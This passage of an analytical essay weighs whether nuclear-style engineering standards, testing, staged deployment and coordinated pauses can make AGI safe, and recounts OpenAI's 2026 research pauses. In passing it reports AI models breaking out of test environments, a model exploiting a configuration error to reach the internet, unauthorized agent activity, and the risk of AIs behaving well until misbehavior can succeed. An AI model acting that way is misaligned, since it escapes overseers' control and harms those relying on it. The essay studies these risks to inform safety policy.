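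Byrnes thinks none of this applies directly to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that can match highly capable people across a wide range of work. He imagines an AGI that founds and runs a company, as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. In 1994 nobody could have written instructions for running a modern cloud computing business, because no such business existed yet. The AGI would be valuable because it too could do things nobody had thought of. A bridge designer knows what a bridge has to do, but nobody could specify what this AGI should be doing on a given day.

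But Byrnes also thinks AGI needs these practices more than almost anything else does. The solar probe's designers could test their sensor against heat and radiation, but they couldn't try it out in the sun's atmosphere. It had to work the first time, and it did. Likewise, no safe test can fully reproduce the first real opportunity AGIs will have to take power irreversibly. Developers will therefore need to understand the system well enough to predict how it will behave at that point, and they will need safe tests that could prove the prediction wrong. Byrnes suspects that the specification would have to describe the AGI's motivation or disposition, not its individual actions. He says he doesn't know how to do this and that nobody is close.

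He agrees with Achiam that the engineering standards matter, but directs the criticism at OpenAI and the other companies racing to build AGI. He thinks they have neither the ability nor the time to meet those standards, and mostly don't want to.

Byrnes rejects the objection that a specification only has to state what an AGI must not do, such as break the law. He argues that an AGI which obeys the letter of a list of prohibitions will find loopholes, however long the list is. If it obeys the spirit, the list needs only one item, "Don't do bad things". Developers don't know how to guarantee either kind of obedience. This argument is persuasive about guarantees but less so about the value of long specifications for today's models. A commenter on Byrnes's post points out that writing them is already a large part of AI companies' safety work, since the companies have to decide how a model should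 respond to requests for medical advice or for help making a biological weapon. A model trained only not to do bad things would have to guess what its developer wanted in these cases.

Byrnes's standard is also higher than the one early reactors met. The regulators who set the 1973 cladding limits missed the effect of hydrogen, and their successors had decades to discover it. This supports his main point. Reactor engineers understood their system much better than AI developers understand theirs and still needed second chances, so AI developers will probably need them too.

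### Whether gradual progress allows trial and error

Supporters of iterative deployment can reply that AI will improve gradually, so each new model will face only a slightly different situation than the last model did. If the stakes are low and developers can test almost exactly what they care about, they can fix problems as they appear without a deep theory.

Byrnes thinks the speed of progress makes no difference. Eventually there may be millions of AGIs, each thinking much faster than a person, that keep learning, coordinate with one another and invent new technologies. He finds it implausible that a sandbox test could match that situation in every way that matters. He draws an analogy to the fear that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere, where testing a bomb a tenth as powerful and then one a fifth as powerful wouldn't make the full-sized bomb safe.

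The analogy holds for failures that give no warning. If ignition begins at 65 percent of full power, someone who raises the power by 10 percentage points at a time passes six tests and destroys the world in the seventh. Smaller steps would only add more successful tests before that. But small steps would help if the testers could measure something that changed before ignition, such as how quickly the heated air lost its energy, and knew the value at which ignition starts. For AI, gradual progress helps most with failures that begin on a small scale. Agents have already broken out of test environments without causing a catastrophe, so some dangerous behavior appears early, but nobody has shown that all of it will.

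Some commenters think engineers should first aim for high reliability in smaller parts. One suggests trying to make a single language model response resist certain attacks 99.99 percent of the time, just as engineers can make a car's brakes reliable without solving every traffic problem. Byrnes answers that a car can be 99.99 percent reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and still fail at high speed in cold rain. He distinguishes reliability, which is doing a particular task in familiar conditions, from robustness, which is continuing to do it when conditions change. He thinks language models are better at reliability than robustness, and every one so far can be jailbroken.

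Other commenters suggest limiting how much the conditions change. An AI that only proves theorems, or writes software inside a sealed environment, could be very useful while having few ways to affect the world. Engineers could then focus on the seal, which is much simpler than the AI. Another suggestion is a switch that cuts a data center's power and has no connection to the network. Engineers could make it very reliable without predicting what the AI will do, but people would still have to know when to use it. Both ideas are much less useful if customers want an AI that can run a company.

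A more ambitious proposal is to rely on redundancy. A commenter with experience in distributed computing suggests that developers will be aligning a whole data center of AIs and can use the good ones to contain the bad ones. But copies of one model share its flaws, as reactors of one design do. A commenter on *Six thoughts on AI safety* objects that AIs would be far more alike than people are and would become misaligned for the same reason. Redundancy therefore needs AIs that fail for different reasons, but even models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

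### Yudkowsky and Soares on having one chance

Reactor designers learned a great deal from Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would probably kill everyone, think people won't be able to learn about it this way. In *Won’t AI differ from all the historical precedents?*, they write that when a nuclear plant explodes, people elsewhere can learn from it and do better next time, but that humanity gets only one shot at superintelligence.

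They accept that aligning AI could in principle be easier than nuclear engineering in one respect, because engineers who really understood AI could choose how it thinks, whereas nobody can choose the physics of a reactor. But they believe nobody is anywhere near understanding AI that well. Physicists, by contrast, can calculate roughly how powerful a nuclear weapon will be before they build it.

The argument requires only that at some point an AI can defeat any attempt to correct it, and that no earlier test reliably shows what it will do then. Not every AI failure has to be fatal. If both conditions hold, a thousand successful corrections of failures in weaker models are relevant only to the extent that the same causes and remedies apply to that AI.

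The best argument for relying on fast correction is that warning events may come before a catastrophe. Weaker or overconfident models may try something dangerous and fail, which would give developers a precursor to study. The Hugging Face break-in was one such warning, and OpenAI responded by changing its training, monitoring and security. How much these warnings reduce the risk depends on how often they come and whether people act on them. For example, if the risk of catastrophe would be 10 percent without warnings, it falls to 6 percent if half the possible catastrophes have a recognizable precursor and developers prevent 80 percent of those. Reducing it to 1 percent would require preventing 90 percent of all the possible catastrophes, for instance by getting warnings of 95 percent of them and responding well to 95 percent of those warnings.

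Both figures could be much lower in practice. The owner of Davis-Besse had plenty of warning before the corrosion was found in 2002. An AI that plans well also has a reason to behave until it expects misbehavior to succeed, so the most dangerous systems could be the ones that give the fewest warnings. Warnings from less capable models can still be useful, because developers who find the cause of the misbehavior may be able to remove it before a model is clever enough to wait.

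OpenAI's belief in continuous progress suggests a different reply. If the first AGI is one system in a long series, there may never be a single decisive test, and the AIs that exist at each step can help control the next one. OpenAI expects models to soon do most of its security work, including defending against other models. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt this will matter much. They think an AI would already have to be very capable and well aligned to help with the hardest part, and that people have no good way to judge whether its solution is correct. This objection is weaker for practical work such as finding holes in a sandbox, where people can check the result.

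In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger thezvi accepts that OpenAI's position is strong given its assumptions, but rejects the assumption that AI progress will have no phase changes, in which a system's situation or behavior changes in kind. The long-running model is a small example of why he might be right, because its greater persistence was enough to change how it treated restrictions. OpenAI could repair the damage because the model was still weak enough to control.

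The one-chance argument is therefore strongest for a system that could prevent its own correction, and is weak against iterative deployment of models that clearly couldn't. But developers may not know exactly when their models become able to prevent correction, because a test score may understate a model's ability.

### Keeping models in service longer

Keeping each model in service longer would make AI more like nuclear power, but extending a model's clean record from 16 months to 32 would only halve the upper bound on its failure rate. The extra time would be more useful for finding problems that depend on new circumstances, such as a tax season or an election. It would also let customers learn a model's weaknesses before they had to start again with a new one.

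Keeping old models available also creates a security risk. GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol does, so an attacker who can use either will choose Sol if it is capable enough for the job. Very weak models are fairly safe to keep because they can't help an attacker much. The worst case is a model capable enough to help with serious crimes but built before its developer knew how to protect it well. The developer can put newer safeguards around it, but must then test them on every old model it keeps, while attackers may be using the latest tools. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity action plan* predicts that advanced hacking abilities will spread quickly beyond a few leading American companies.

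One compromise is to keep old models available only to approved customers with stable, well-defined work. A hospital that uses a model to sort letters would gain from another two years with the same model, while someone who wants help with new software vulnerabilities probably wouldn't. Anthropic has also promised to preserve the weights of retired models, which could help researchers compare generations without making the old models available to everyone.

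### Smaller steps and staged access

Smaller steps between models could make old evidence more relevant. According to the forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's first safety framework called for tests of dangerous abilities at least every time effective training computation doubled. Anthropic's October 2024 policy used a fourfold increase instead. If a developer increased effective computation 100-fold, OpenAI's rule would require about seven rounds of tests and Anthropic's about four.

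*A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* gives a reason to prefer the smaller step. Earlier research found that in-context learning, the ability to learn a task from examples in a request, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in computation. A model might therefore change in an important way over a threefold increase or less. Because of the effects of post-training, computation is only a rough measure of a step's size, so a developer would also need to limit changes in tested behavior.

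At a given rate of progress, smaller improvements between models mean shorter service for each model. Suppose ability rises by 12 points a year on some scale. A company can release one model a year that is 12 points better, or six models that are each two points better and are each the newest for two months. The annual model builds up a longer record, but that record is weaker evidence about its successor. The company can have both small steps and long service only if it accepts less than 12 points a year.

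Staged access is easier to reconcile with commercial pressure. The developer gives a new model to a few users first and widens access if nothing goes wrong. OpenAI says it may limit some future models to trusted users or secure settings, or keep an AI private and release only tools and technologies that the AI has developed.

The first stage limits the harm a model can do, but it also provides less evidence about how often the model fails. Suppose 1 percent of users try a model for two weeks and make 14 million requests without a serious failure. The 3/T rule gives an upper bound of about one failure in 4.7 million requests. At that rate, a full release handling 100 million requests a day would have about 21 serious failures a day. Another two weeks with 10 percent of users, also without a failure, would lower the bound to about two a day. The two stages take four weeks, nearly half of the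 60 days that have recently separated versions of Opus.

Early users may also differ from later ones. A trial with approved security companies won't show how criminals will use a model, and a developer's own staff may notice strange behavior that ordinary customers would miss. A developer can reduce this problem by adding more users, and more kinds of users, at each stage.

The stages have to begin before release. The Hugging Face attack came from a test inside OpenAI and was carried out mostly by a model that the company never planned to offer to customers, so a cautious public launch would not have prevented it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already required safeguards during development once a model reached the "Critical" level, whether or not the company planned to release it. In August 2026 the company had to apply that rule to Astra.

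### What OpenAI paused in August 2026

The slowdown began with security repairs. Right after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running its leading models on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored restricted code execution, then reviewed the paused work piece by piece. At a security conference in early August, an OpenAI engineer said the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

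On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, based on new tests and expert judgment, the company couldn't rule out that Astra had critical hacking abilities. Astra had not taken part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI paused internal work with the model that didn't meet stricter security requirements and extended its monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent.

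On August 18, OpenAI described a broader slowdown. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while staff strengthened the research environments and attacked them to find weaknesses. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and it was using smaller runs to study how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. Much of the other work on Astra also remained paused until staff could move it to more secure systems, starting with safety research.

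Altman said no single event had led to the decision. According to 杨, he pointed to a series of research observations of varying degrees of misalignment as abilities grew faster than expected. He also said the decision was not a sign of imminent catastrophe.

OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. It moved many researchers and much computing power to alignment and monitoring, and its executives wouldn't estimate how long the delay would last. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026) reports that Altman still expected to release new models soon and said the pause would affect later ones. GPT-6 Astra came out in September, so customers noticed little effect at first.

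The pause came at a bad time commercially. 刘 reports that OpenAI's revenue was $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up 18 percent from the first, while its operating loss grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Anthropic's revenue that quarter was more than $11.5 billion, and some OpenAI investors were disappointed. OpenAI's second-quarter loss averages about $1.9 billion every two weeks. The pause didn't cause this loss, but waiting can be expensive for a company losing money at that rate.

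Some people suspected the announcement was marketing, or cover for a training run that had gone badly. 刘 notes that outsiders could hardly tell the difference, because they couldn't check whether OpenAI had finished its security work. The later cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra makes the marketing explanation less likely but doesn't prove why OpenAI paused in August.

The repairs were incomplete. In September, an internal research model exploited a configuration error and briefly got limited access to the internet. OpenAI again stopped training and testing its most capable models and resumed on October 1, this time with no internet access for frontier training, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters report published by KSL. Later that month, METR and Redwood Research found several more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. By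 then the company had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

OpenAI used the pause to fix real weaknesses and stopped again when it found another, but two weeks were too short to find everything. Nobody gained operating experience with the models while they were paused, though the smaller training runs did provide some at lower risk. A pause is useful when the developer has particular repairs or tests to finish. OpenAI now wants structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, which would give each pause a condition for ending. A commenter on *Carefully bootstrapped alignment is organizationally hard* argues that companies also need a condition for starting one, because a developer with no clear plan for when and how to stop is planning to continue into danger.

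### Competition and coordinated pauses

A company that slows down alone may lose its lead without making the world safer. Anthropic used this argument in February 2026 when it withdrew its commitment to pause. According to its policy, as quoted by Axios, one developer stopping to add safeguards while others carried on without strong ones could result in "a world that is less safe".

Pausing is easier for a company with a large lead. A company two months ahead of its nearest rival could stop for six weeks and still be ahead, but one level with its rivals would fall six weeks behind, and its customers could easily move to another model. Anthropic's remaining promise to delay when it has a clear lead therefore offers the least protection when the race is closest. A commenter on Byrnes's post who worked on large cloud systems says that each improvement in reliability beyond about 99.9 percent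 costs far more than the last, partly because engineers can add fewer features and have to add them more slowly. He expects competitors to overtake anyone who is serious about safety.

The events of 2026 don't fully support this pessimism. OpenAI slowed down while its investors were asking for faster growth, and Anthropic announced its own delay in November. But neither company agreed to wait for the other, and both delays were short compared with the time needed to build a record of rare failures.

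After the August announcement, Altman said that the whole industry would eventually need common safety standards and that OpenAI would act alone until then, according to 凤凰网's *突发！OpenAI下一代模型Astra项目生变* (2026). In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposed that the leading companies jointly pace AI development, with governments changing the incentives and helping to monitor the companies. It promised detailed proposals later.

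A joint slowdown would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of moving slowly, and could allow both smaller changes between models and longer use of each one. It would also require inspectors to check whether companies had stopped training. A reactor inspector can see that a plant has shut down, but someone inspecting an AI company would need its computing records to tell whether a training run had paused or continued under another name.
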